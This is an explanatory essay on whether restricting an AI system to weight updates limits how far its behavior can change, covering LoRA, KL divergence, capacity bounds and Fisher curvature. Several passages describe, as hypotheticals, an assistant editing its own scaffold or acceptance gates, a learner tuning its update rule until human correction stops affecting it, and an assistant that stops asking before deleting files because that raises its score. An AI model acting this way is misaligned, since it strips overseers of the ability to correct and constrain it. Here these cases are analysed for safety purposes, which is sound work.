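# Does restricting a learning system to weight updates limit how much its behavior can change?

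## Background: weights, code, context and behavior

A modern AI system, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, is built around a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets the weights. Most of these systems use a language model, a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Ordinary software around the network feeds it text and acts on its output.

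A learning system can change because its numerical weights change, or because somebody rewrites its software or redesigns its network. Many people consider weight changes safer because the program stays the same. Judging whether they are right requires some understanding of what the weights do, what the rest of the system does, and how to measure a change in behavior.

### What determines an output

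When a programmer tells a coding assistant that the login test is failing, the assistant opens files, edits them, runs the tests and reports back. Four things determine what it does: the architecture of its network, the weights, the model's input text, and the scaffold, which is the ordinary software around the model.

The architecture is the fixed plan of the network's layers, their sizes and how they connect. For example, one version of Olmo 3, an open family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, has about 7 billion weights. According to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), it has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, which means the network represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. The weights are the numbers that fill in this plan. Most of them are arranged in large grids called matrices, and the network computes mostly by multiplying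 lists by matrices.

The network runs once for each token of output. It converts the text so far into lists of numbers, passes them through its layers, and produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks a token, often with some randomness, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. All information about this programmer and this bug therefore has to reach the network through that text. The text includes the request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), any files opened so far and the record of earlier steps.

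Much of the text comes from the scaffold. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents and found the same seven parts in nearly all of them: a control loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, permissions, a way to coordinate sub-agents, and support for user extensions. The smallest of the eleven has about 100 lines of code and a single tool, the command line. Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools. Barbaste and colleagues prefer the word "harness" and treat "scaffold" as a near-synonym. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* puts the instructions and tool descriptions in the scaffold and the loop in the harness. In its broad sense, "scaffold" covers both.

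A run of complaints about Claude Code in March and April 2026 gives some idea of how much sits outside the weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes, all in the product around the model:

- Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, so the model generated less reasoning before it answered.
- A bug in the code that manages conversation history deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, once a session had sat idle for an hour. The assistant became forgetful and repetitive.
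- A new line in the system prompt capped the length of replies, and one evaluation fell by 3%.

Customers who reached the same models directly, through Anthropic's programming interface, were unaffected.

The scaffold can matter much more than that. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games under two scaffolds, at the same maximum reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a plain scaffold that carried forward only the notes the model wrote, and 98.6% with one that also preserved its private reasoning and condensed long histories. When OpenAI turned on much the same features for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

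Weights and scaffold are not independent, either. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that developers now train leading models with a particular scaffold in the loop, so the weights end up fitted to that scaffold.

For the coding assistant, the things that could change look like this:

| Part | What it is in the assistant | A possible change |
|---|---|---|
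| Weights | The billions of numbers in the network | Further training on the company's own code |
| Prompt | Standing instructions and the programmer's request | A new line forbidding edits to test files |
| Memory | Notes the scaffold saves and later puts back into the text | A saved note that the team dislikes long functions |
| Tools | Actions the scaffold can carry out | Access to the web, or to the live database |
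| Code | The control loop and permission checks, and behind them the training code and the architecture | A rewrite of the check that runs before a file is deleted |

### One training step

Training repeats one small operation many thousands of times:

**new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient**

The loss is a single number that measures how bad the model's outputs were on the current batch of examples. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. Each update multiplies the gradient by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights, which moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, a weight of 0.500 with a gradient entry of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.480. The billions of other weights change in the same step, each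 by its own amount.

The OLMo 2 runs in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), however, used the AdamW optimizer at every stage. AdamW rescales each gradient entry by a running estimate of its recent size. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* notes that with optimizers of this family, a weight moves by approximately the learning rate at each step, whether its gradient is large or small.

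*WildTrace* (2026) trained the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 at small learning rates, 0.00008 when it learned from example answers and 0.000001 during reinforcement learning, which lasted 450 steps. Even if each reinforcement learning step contained four updates and every update moved a weight in the same direction, the weight would end only about 0.002 from where it started.

### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

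Developers usually train a language model in stages, which share an update rule but differ in data and loss. The architecture can also stay the same. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained a model with a billion weights through all three stages below without changing its architecture.

**Pretraining** starts from random weights and adjusts them on a huge quantity of text to lower a loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the token that comes next. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage. A pretrained model continues text fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Llama 3.1 405B, after pretraining alone, received the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George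 W. Bush, then went on to Jeb Bush, John McCain, gambling law and the Gregorian calendar.

**Supervised fine-tuning** uses the same next-token loss but trains on examples of the desired behavior, such as a bug report followed by a good fix. Usually only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. According to Lambert, the classic 2022 recipe used around 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3, a later open recipe, used around a million. Tülu 3 405B, which started from the same Llama base, answers the 2006 question in two sentences and stops.

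**Reinforcement learning** trains a model on scores instead of a target text. The model generates several answers to a prompt. A test suite, a checker of mathematical results, or a second model trained on human preferences then scores them. The update makes the tokens in better-scoring answers more likely and those in worse-scoring ones less likely. For the coding assistant, the score might be whether the tests pass after the edit. Someone has to choose how edits are scored, but doesn't have to write down what a good edit looks like.

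Fine-tuning means further training of an already trained model, usually on a small, specific dataset. A frozen model is one whose weights no longer change. Some systems keep training on new experience after release, which is called continual learning.

### Training only a few numbers: LoRA

Updating every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so engineers often train a small add-on instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the most popular version. It freezes an original weight matrix W and adds a product of two thin matrices to it:

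**W′ = W + AB**

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Then A has 4,096 rows and r columns, and B has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is a small number called the rank. (Hu and colleagues swap the letters and include a scaling constant, but neither difference matters here.) Training adjusts only A and B. One of them starts at zero, so their product is also zero and the model's behavior is initially unchanged.

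The full matrix holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 1, A and B hold 4,096 each, or 8,192 together, which is one trained number for every 2,048 in the matrix. At rank 8, a common setting, they hold 65,536 together.

Although A and B contain far fewer numbers than W, their product AB is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the same size as W. At rank 1, each entry of AB is a number from A times a number from B, so all 16.8 million entries of W′ can differ from those of W. But the changes must follow a restricted pattern. A rank-1 adapter computes a single number from the incoming list, which measures how strongly the list matches B, and adds that multiple of A to the outgoing list. Engineers can keep the adapter as a separate file and swap it in and out, or add AB into W permanently, which leaves an ordinary model of the original size.

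Hu and colleagues used small adapters to cut the number of trained parameters in the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000, and matched or beat full fine-tuning on the tasks they tried. According to Thinking Machines, a rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, less than 0.05% of the model. In its experiments with reinforcement learning on math problems, adapters that small did as well as full fine-tuning. In supervised training, they fell behind once the dataset grew too large for the adapter to store.

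### Behavior, and how far it has moved

The behavior of a language model is a mapping from inputs to output probabilities. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, write it as p(y|x), the probability of response y given prompt x. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Behavior in this sense includes what the model would output on prompts nobody has typed.

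Behavioral distance is how much the outputs differ before and after a change, on a stated set of inputs. Because it compares only outputs, the same measure works for new weights, a new prompt or a new model. Oyama and colleagues used it for all three. They placed 552 models on one map, then tracked how each one shifted when they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts.

How much a model's behavior changes is also different from how well it performs. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) separates measures of capability, such as the percentage of correct answers, from measures of distance, such as the percentage of answers that switched between right and wrong. If an update breaks fifty correct answers and fixes fifty wrong ones, accuracy stays the same even though a hundred answers have changed.

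The usual measure of distance between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For probabilities P before a change and Q after it,

**KL(P‖Q) = sum over outcomes of P × ln(P / Q)**

The divergence is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Suppose the coding assistant finds a file it could delete. It asks first with probability 0.9 and deletes without asking with probability 0.1. After an update, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23 nats. Identical probabilities would give zero. Swapping "before" and "after" gives 0.31 nats, so KL is not a distance in the everyday sense, and a reported figure should come with its direction.

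A larger divergence in nats does not always mean a larger change in behavior. In the example, asking is still the more likely outcome, so an assistant that always took its most probable option would behave exactly as before. If the probability of asking had instead gone from 0.55 to 0.45, the divergence would be only 0.02 nats, less than a tenth as much, but that assistant would switch from asking to deleting. The divergence can also be small when a rare outcome becomes much more common. If deletion without asking goes from one time in a thousand to one in a hundred, the divergence is about 0.007 nats.

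Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 open models with 802 altered copies of them. Each original and its copy were run over the same text to count how often the most probable next token changed. For small changes, the rate was roughly a constant times the square root of the KL divergence, but the constant ranged from 0.13 to 0.565 depending on the model and the text. At 0.01 nats per token, that is 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens. The alterations were compression and random noise, so the constants may well differ for fine-tuning. Because the constant also depends on the text, the same KL figure from two sources can correspond to different rates of token change.

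KL also does not measure whether a difference matters. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used a score based on KL to look for the places where two models disagreed most, and found mainly low-level differences, such as the style of headings and formulas.

The measured divergence also depends on the choice of inputs. Oyama and colleagues define the divergence for one prompt and then average it over a distribution of prompts, which the person measuring has to choose. For the coding assistant, it might be 500 past bug reports in Python. After an update, the average over those reports could be close to zero even if the assistant behaves quite differently when asked to clean up a server, or on the one bug report in ten thousand that contains a password.

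## State what a weights-only rule holds fixed and why it seems safer

Suppose the company that runs the coding assistant promises that the assistant will keep learning, but only through updates to its weights, and that its architecture, training code and scaffold will stay as they are. There are good reasons to find this weights-only rule reassuring. The assistant still runs the program that engineers reviewed. Every later version is a new set of values for the same list of numbers, and people wrote the procedure that sets those values and can inspect it.

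### Turing, Wiener and Samuel on machines that learn

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) noticed that a learning machine seems paradoxical. A machine's rules should completely describe how it will react, whatever its history, so it seems they can't change as it learns. His answer was that learning changes a more modest kind of rule, one with "only an ephemeral validity". He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws are passed and repealed under it. In the coding assistant, the network's plan and the update formula correspond to the constitution, and the weights correspond to the ordinary laws.

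Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to predict its behavior to some extent. He also saw little difference between a program and what it learns. He wanted to build a simple "child machine" and educate it, and he compared it to a new notebook with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets. For his purposes, mechanism and writing were "almost synonymous". For example, the machine might learn an instruction about which logical step to try first, and such instructions can turn a poor reasoner into a brilliant one without changing the built-in logic.

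By 1960, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a checkers program that learned largely by adjusting coefficients. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of factors that might matter, but didn't specify their signs or relative weights. After 8 or 10 hours of play, the program could beat him.

A simplified version shows how changing the weights can change a move. Suppose a position gives the program two extra pieces but three fewer available moves than its opponent. With a weight of 1.0 on pieces and 0.2 on mobility, the position scores 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, which is favorable. If play raises the mobility weight to 0.8, the same position scores 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, and the program avoids it even though its code hasn't changed.

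Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, used these programs to attack the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. He granted that the list of factors was rigid, but the programs still beat their programmers with tactics and weightings that nobody had foreseen, and so escaped from the programmers' "completely effective control". He was partly concerned about speed, because people might understand what a machine was doing only after it had done it.

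Samuel replied in the journal *Science* that September that a machine "is not a genie" and that, barring an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still considered Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

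The two positions are largely compatible. Samuel wrote the checkers program's complete recipe for changing its coefficients, but he didn't know which coefficients it would produce until the machine had played its games. Similarly, the coding assistant's training code specifies how each weight will change on a given batch of examples, but somebody has to run the training and observe the assistant to find out how it behaves after a million such updates.

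### Programs that rewrite themselves

A different worry concerns programs that change their own instructions. Early computer scientists thought that serious learning might require this. *Computers and Automata*, a 1953 paper, describes a hypothetical program that an operator could teach anything, and supposes that it would "modify and extend itself" as it learned. Computers of the time could already change their own instructions, but nobody knew how to write such a program.

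In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the early 2000s, can replace any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements, once it has proved that the replacement will increase its expected score on a goal it was given. An engineer's review of its original code therefore doesn't cover the code it later writes for itself.

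A system that can only adjust its weights seems safer by comparison. The choice between the two is also becoming practical. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, reports that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes to deployed systems, and some agents now rewrite their own scaffolds.

People on online AI safety forums have argued over whether ordinary learning counts as self-modification. One proposal was to put a hard barrier around some of an AI's code and let the AI learn freely outside it. Critics replied that learning a fact, or even making a promise, also changes what an agent does later, so it isn't obvious what the barrier should protect. Some said that gradient descent, the weight-update procedure described earlier, isn't self-modification because the system doesn't choose when to train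 or what to train on. Those who disagreed asked what checks anyone places on the changes that gradient descent makes.

An assistant could obey a weights-only rule while selecting its own training examples and deciding when to train on them, which would give it a good deal of control over what it became. A company that wants people to direct the changes has to say who picks the data and the timing, as well as which files may change.

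### What the rule holds fixed

Suppose the coding assistant has 7 billion weights. A weights-only rule fixes at least the following:

- **The number of parameters.** At 16 bits each, the weights fill 14 gigabytes before and after every update.
- **The computation per token.** The network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 14 billion operations for each token, plus an amount that grows with the length of the text. Training changes the numbers it multiplies, and leaves the number of multiplications alone.
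- **The input and output channels.** The vocabulary of tokens stays the same, and a text-only model doesn't acquire hearing.
- **The permissions.** If the scaffold has no connection to the live database, no set of weights will create one.

The last item depends on holding the scaffold fixed, which the rule as defined here requires. But people may also say "only the weights change" about a product whose prompts and tools change every week, and then the permissions aren't fixed.

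These limits are real, and the one on permissions is probably the most valuable, but they restrict only what the assistant has to work with, not how it uses it. The computation per token is fixed, but the number of tokens can change. An update that teaches the model to reason for 10,000 tokens instead of 100 multiplies the computation per answer by at least a hundred, unless the scaffold caps the length. The number of possible replies is also very large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible replies of 100 tokens, all available both before and after an update.

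Even with the command line as its only tool, the coding assistant could run any program its account has permission to run. If that account can also edit the folder containing the scaffold, the assistant can change its own code, and only its habit of leaving the folder alone enforces the weights-only rule.

### The argument from capacity

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) gives the best formal argument for keeping a learner inside a fixed family of functions. It examines when a system that changes itself can still learn reliably from limited evidence. The answer depends on the family's capacity, meaning how rich it is, which the paper measures by Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension.

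A family of functions that output yes or no *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every possible way of assigning yes and no to those inputs, some function in the family outputs exactly those answers. The VC dimension of the family is the size of the largest set it can shatter, or infinite if there is no largest set.

For example, rules of the form "yes if the file is larger than k" have a VC dimension of 1, even though k can take infinitely many values. For any single file, some value of k produces a yes and another produces a no. But for two files of different sizes, no value of k produces a yes for the smaller and a no for the larger.

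Wang and colleagues use a richer example, where the answer is yes wherever a polynomial of degree d is positive. Such a polynomial can match any pattern of answers on d + 1 points. It crosses zero at most d times, so it can't match a pattern that alternates along d + 2 points. The VC dimension is therefore d + 1.

A family is learnable in their sense if there is some number of examples after which the learner will very probably pick a function whose error rate is within ε of the best in the family. That number may depend on the accuracy and confidence required, but not on the distribution the examples are drawn from. For a family of VC dimension K, it grows roughly as K / ε². If the dimension is infinite, no number is enough. However many examples the learner has seen, there is a larger set of inputs on which the family can produce every combination of answers, so the examples don't determine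 the answers on the remaining inputs.

A self-modifying system can change the family of hypotheses it chooses from. In the polynomial example, the learner might raise the degree by one whenever this improves the fit to its data. If the degree has no cap, the VC dimension can grow without limit. A coding agent can do something similar when it adds memories, a planner and new rules for choosing edits, each of which helps on the visible tests.

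The main theorem is that learnability survives self-modification if and only if the *union* of all the families the system can reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each family separately is not enough. A family containing a single function has dimension zero because it allows only one output for each input, but a system that could move freely among all such families could end up with any function.

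A weights-only rule passes this test. The answer to a yes-or-no question about the assistant, such as whether its most probable action on a given input is to ask before deleting, depends only on the input and the weights, because every version of the assistant has the same architecture. Seven billion 16-bit weights hold 112 billion bits, so there are at most 2^(112 billion) possible versions. Shattering n inputs requires at least 2^n different functions, so the VC dimension can't exceed 112 billion. This limit is very large but finite, and no amount of further training can raise it.

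The theorem's guarantee, however, depends on whether everything the agent can reach stays under a common capacity cap, not on whether the agent changes weights or code. An agent that rewrites its training code to use a different optimizer or learning rate stays inside the same family, so the guarantee still holds. It can even redesign its architecture under that cap. But a growing memory that the system searches can enlarge the family even if the code stays the same. A weights-only rule is one way to bound capacity, but it forbids many changes that would preserve the guarantee.

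### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into a test for accepting or rejecting a proposed change, which they call Two-Gate. The system must pass both parts:

1. **Validation:** measured error after ≤ measured error before − (2ε + τ)
2. **Capacity:** the new family lies inside a reference family, chosen in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K

The errors come from a separate validation set. Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured and true error for any function in the reference family, and τ is the true improvement the rule requires.

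Suppose ε is 0.02 and τ is 0.01. If the old version has a measured error of 0.20, the new version's must be 0.15 or less. The rule subtracts ε twice because both measurements can be off by that much. In the worst case, the old version's true error is 0.18 and the new version's is 0.17, which is still an improvement of 0.01. Since every accepted change lowers the true error by at least 0.01, a system that starts at a true error of 0.20 can accept at most 15 changes if the best function in the reference family has an error of 0.05. The system can reuse the same validation examples throughout, as long as nobody used them to choose the reference family or the thresholds.

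The guarantee fails if the system can edit the gates, because it may then gain by weakening them. Wang and colleagues say that the gates must be unchangeable, enforced from outside, or editable only in ways that preserve the cap, but they do not settle how to protect whatever checks those edits. This favors a weights-only rule, because the gates are code and a system that truly cannot change its code cannot weaken them.

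### What bounded capacity leaves open

For a large language model, the guarantee requires an unrealistic amount of data. With a VC dimension of 112 billion and ε at 0.02, the formula K / ε² gives about 280 trillion validation examples. The true dimension may be lower, but even one hundredth of 112 billion would require 2.8 trillion examples. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern networks often learn far better than worst-case bounds predict. They also assume that examples are drawn independently from an unchanging source. A coding assistant doesn't meet that condition if its own edits help cause the next month's bug reports.

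Even with unlimited data, capacity is the wrong quantity for judging harm. For example, a family might contain only two functions, an assistant that always asks before deleting a file and one that never asks. Its VC dimension is 1, the lowest possible for a family whose functions disagree on any input. A system confined to this family can still go from always asking to never asking in one step.

The validation gate might not stop it either. If "error" means the share of bug reports left unresolved, and the assistant resolves more of them when it never waits for an answer, then the error really does fall and the gate will accept the change. The gate can also miss rare failures. If an update ruins the assistant's behavior on one task in ten thousand, the average error rises by at most 0.0001, which a modest improvement elsewhere will offset.

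Wang and colleagues also prove a result about the size of weight updates. For plain gradient descent, under some smoothness conditions, the expected gap between a system's error on new examples and its error on its training examples is at most

**(2LG / m) × M × e^(βM)**

where m is the number of training examples and M is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. L and G limit how steeply the loss can change with the weights, and β limits how quickly that steepness changes. A small M therefore keeps the gap small. But a small gap only means that the system treats new examples much like the old ones. If the training examples taught it to skip a safety check, it will skip the check on new tasks too.

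Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) also argue, in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, that a system able to rewrite how it learns could keep passing its tests while human feedback gradually stopped affecting it. In their example, a learner updates on both task reward and human correction, and edits its update rule until the coefficient on correction is almost zero. A weights-only rule blocks this route because the coefficient is part of the training code. They add, though, that ordinary networks with no control over their update rule can also lose the ability to learn from new experience.

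### Five claims inside the assumption

The statement that a system is safer because only its weights can change combines five claims. Each could be true while another is false, so evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

A weights-only rule seems safer partly because a small update, such as moving a weight from 0.500 to 0.480, sounds harmless. The network is mostly multiplication and addition, so a small enough change to its weights will produce a small change in its output probabilities. But it is hard to know what counts as small enough when billions of weights move together. The claim that small updates cause small changes therefore needs a figure for how much behavior can change for a given change in the weights.

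**Narrow training has narrow effects.** Someone who trains the assistant on Python bug fixes expects it to get better at fixing Python bugs and to answer medical questions as it did before. This was hardly an issue for Samuel's program, which could only play checkers. But a language model uses the same weights for bug fixes and medical questions, so even a small total change in behavior may appear in an area that nobody meant to train.

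**An update seems to add only what it teaches.** A point of Turing's supports this. He noted that if rewards and punishments are a teacher's only means of communication, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of them. A thousand pass-or-fail scores carry at most a thousand bits, which is far too little to teach a blank network how to break into a server. But it may be plenty to select an ability that a pretrained network already has. Similarly, *Self-Improvement in Language Models* argues that training a model on its own judgments of its answers can't create information the model lacks, but can make good answers much more likely. Whether an update is harmless therefore depends partly on what was in the model beforehand.

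A frozen model gives the same output probabilities whenever it receives the same text, so testing it once can seem enough. But its behavior can still change if the text changes, or the scaffold that supplies it. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies agents that meet each task only once and build up reusable experience without any update to the model's weights. For such a system, a weights-only rule leaves out the learning that happens through this accumulated experience.

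The claim that **weight changes are safer than code changes** is a comparison, so it could hold even if weight changes were quite dangerous, as long as code changes were worse. It also depends on which code is changed, since a new learning rate and a new permission check carry very different risks. A one-line edit can remove the check that runs before a file is deleted, which no weight update can do directly. But the edit is easier to review, because a person can read the changed line before it runs and can't read 7 billion changed weights.

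## Compare the size of a weight change with the size of the behavior change

A developer might call an update small because training adjusted few parameters, the update takes up few bytes, or the weights ended close to where they started. An update that is small by one of these measures is often large by another. A LoRA adapter with few parameters can alter every entry of a large matrix, and ordinary fine-tuning can move billions of weights by a tiny amount each. Whether small updates cause small changes in behavior therefore depends on which measure is used.

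### Counting the models an update can reach

The earlier argument about capacity counted the possible versions of a whole model. For an update that sets only n parameters of b bits each, the same count gives a limit of

**2^b × 2^b × … × 2^b = 2^(nb)**

One 16-bit parameter allows 65,536 models. Thirteen allow 2^208, or about 4 × 10^62. A rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters allows 2^(48 million).

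The bound also limits how much new information an update can hold. A 208-bit update to 13 parameters, trained on 7,500 math problems, can't contain a list of the answers, because even one unpredictable bit per answer would take 7,500 bits. It can't contain a company's source code for the same reason.

But the bound limits only how many behaviors are reachable, and not how far apart they are. The earlier pair of assistants, one that asks before deleting a file and one that doesn't, can fit inside a single network. Suppose the network computes two functions of its input, a and b, and a single parameter g mixes them:

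**f = (1 − g)a + gb**

At g = 0 the network behaves exactly like a, and at g = 1 exactly like b. Suppose a asks before deleting with probability 0.99, and b with probability 0.01. Moving g from 0 to 1 then changes the behavior by 4.5 nats, about twenty times the 0.23 nats in the first example of a KL divergence. The change is the same size even if g can only be 0 or 1, in which case the update is a single bit.

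The weights of a real language model can produce many behaviors, such as a careful code review or a limerick, depending on the prompt. An update can change which behavior appears, even though the model has no parameter labeled g.

The switch also shows why distance in weights is a poor measure of behavior change by itself. If we write g as 1000h, the network can compute exactly the same functions as before, but h only has to move from 0 to 0.001 to replace one assistant with the other. Ordinary networks can be rescaled in a similar way. Many use units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If an engineer multiplies such a unit's incoming weights and added constant by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10, the network's outputs stay the same. But a step of 0.01 in one of the outgoing weights now has ten times the effect.

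### How large an adapter must be to turn one model into another

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, asked how large a LoRA adapter must be to turn one network into another. For transformers, the type of network behind most language models, they considered a frozen model and a target model with random weights, both of which represent each token as a list of D numbers. Their main result is that adapters of rank D/2, rounded up, are enough to make the frozen model match the target exactly on every input.

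The theorem has several conditions:

- The two models have the same number of layers and the same width.
- Neither has skip connections, which in real transformers add a layer's input to its output.
- The weight matrices, and certain combinations of them, are non-singular, meaning that they have an inverse. Random weights satisfy this with probability 1.
- The update can also set the biases, which are constants that a layer adds after it multiplies by a matrix.

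The factor of one half arises because a transformer uses its matrices in pairs. For example, the attention score between two tokens depends on the product of two matrices. A rank-R change to each matrix can change their product by a matrix of rank up to 2R. No D × D matrix has a rank above D, so R = D/2 is enough to reach any target product.

For a width of 4,096, the theorem requires rank 2,048. An adapter of that rank on one matrix has 2 × 4,096 × 2,048 = 16,777,216 numbers, as many as the matrix itself. The result for random weights is therefore not evidence that a *small* adapter can give a model any behavior whatsoever.

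The more general version of the theorem is more worrying for anyone who relies on low rank as a safeguard, because the required rank depends on the differences between the two models' matrix products, not directly on the width. If those differences never have a rank above 16, rank-8 adapters are enough, however differently the two models behave.

Zeng and Lee prove that a suitable adapter exists, but not that training will find it. Their theorem gives a sufficient rank, so a smaller one may also work. In their tests on small transformers of width 16, adapters built by the method in their proof reached essentially zero error at rank 8, as predicted. Adapters trained by gradient descent did better than the constructed ones at low ranks and worse at high ranks.

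The same paper shows that the location of the trainable numbers also matters. In one example, a simple network with 8 layers of width 16 and random weights has to match a target with a single layer. Rank-2 adapters on all 8 layers are enough, and contain 2 × 2 × 16 × 8 = 512 numbers, not counting biases. Retraining every weight in the last 7 layers changes 7 × 256 = 1,792 numbers, more than three times as many, but can't produce an exact match. The frozen first layer turns some different inputs into the same list of zeros, and no later layer can separate them.

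### A formula for small steps

If the change to the weights is small enough, a simple formula relates it to the KL divergence. Let p(y) be the probability of response y to some prompt under the old weights, and let d be the list of changes to the weights. The log probability under the new weights is approximately

**ln p_new(y) ≈ ln p(y) + sᵀd + ½ dᵀHd**

Here s is the gradient of ln p(y), with one entry per weight, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of ln p(y). The term sᵀd is the sum of the products of matching entries of s and d.

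The KL divergence from the old model to the new one is the average of ln p(y) − ln p_new(y) over responses drawn from the old model, so it equals the negative of the average of the last two terms.

The average of s is zero. Since s equals ∇p(y)/p(y), its average is the sum over responses of p(y) × ∇p(y)/p(y), which equals the sum of ∇p(y). Probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero.

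The second-derivative matrix H equals ∇²p(y)/p(y) − ssᵀ. The average of its first part is zero for the same reason, which leaves minus the average of ssᵀ. That average is the Fisher information matrix, F. Therefore

**KL(old‖new) ≈ ½ dᵀFd**

For a whole set of prompts, F is the average of the matrices for the individual prompts.

F determines how sensitive the outputs are to each direction in which the weights could move. If u is a direction of length 1, its curvature is uᵀFu, and a step of length ℓ in that direction gives a divergence of about ½ × curvature × ℓ². Consider two updates of the same length, 0.01:

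- Along a direction with curvature 10,000, the divergence is ½ × 10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5 nats.
- Along a direction with curvature 0.01, it is ½ × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.0000005 nats.

The first update changes the outputs a million times as much as the second, by this measure.

A single weight can have either curvature. Suppose the probability that the coding assistant deletes a file without asking is 1/(1 + e^(−cw)), where w is the weight and c is a fixed number set by the rest of the network. At w = 0, the probability is 0.5 and the curvature is c²/4. If c is 200, the curvature is 10,000, and raising w by 0.01 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.88. If c is 0.2, the curvature is 0.01, and the same increase in w raises the probability to only 0.5005. The formula overestimates the divergence in the first case, giving 0.5 nats instead of 0.43, because it becomes less accurate as the change grows.

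The formula also shows why random noise is a weak test of what training can do. If a model has a million independent directions, one with curvature 10,000 and the rest with curvature 0.01, the average curvature is about 0.02. A random step of length 0.01 then changes the outputs by about 0.000001 nats on average, while a step of the same length along the steep direction changes them by half a nat. Training follows the gradient of the loss rather than a random direction, and the gradient tends to point along directions that affect the outputs strongly.

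The length of a step also depends on how many weights move. If n weights each move by δ, the length is δ × √n. In the reinforcement learning run on Olmo 3 described earlier, each weight could move by at most about 0.002. With 7 billion weights, the step could still have a length of about 150, which is much too long to assume it is small without checking.

Finally, F depends on which prompts it is averaged over. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 has a curvature of 10,000 along some direction, and the rest have none. The average curvature is 1, so a step of 0.01 produces an average divergence of 0.00005 nats, but the divergence on the sensitive prompt is 0.5 nats.

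F is too large to store for a model with 7 billion weights, since it would have about 5 × 10^19 entries. Engineers sometimes estimate only its diagonal, which has one number per weight but omits interactions between weights. After an update, it is usually easier to run the old and new models on the same prompts and compute the divergence directly.

### Why worst-case bounds are usually too loose

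The Fisher formula is an approximation, so it can't guarantee that an update is harmless. For some networks, we can get a guarantee by tracing the update's effect layer by layer.

Suppose a network has L layers, and the matrix in each can lengthen a list of numbers by a factor of at most N. The update adds to each matrix another one that can lengthen a list by a factor of at most δ. If the operations between the matrices never increase distances, then for an input of length 1 the network's final output changes by at most

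**(N + δ)^L − N^L ≈ L × N^(L−1) × δ**

With 32 layers and δ = 0.001, this limit is about 0.03 if N is 1 and about 69 million if N is 2. The network converts its output scores to probabilities, and no probability can change by more than 1, so a limit of 69 million is useless.

The bound is so loose because it covers the worst case at every layer, in which each matrix stretches the input as much as it can and the errors all add up instead of partly canceling. Real inputs rarely come close to this.

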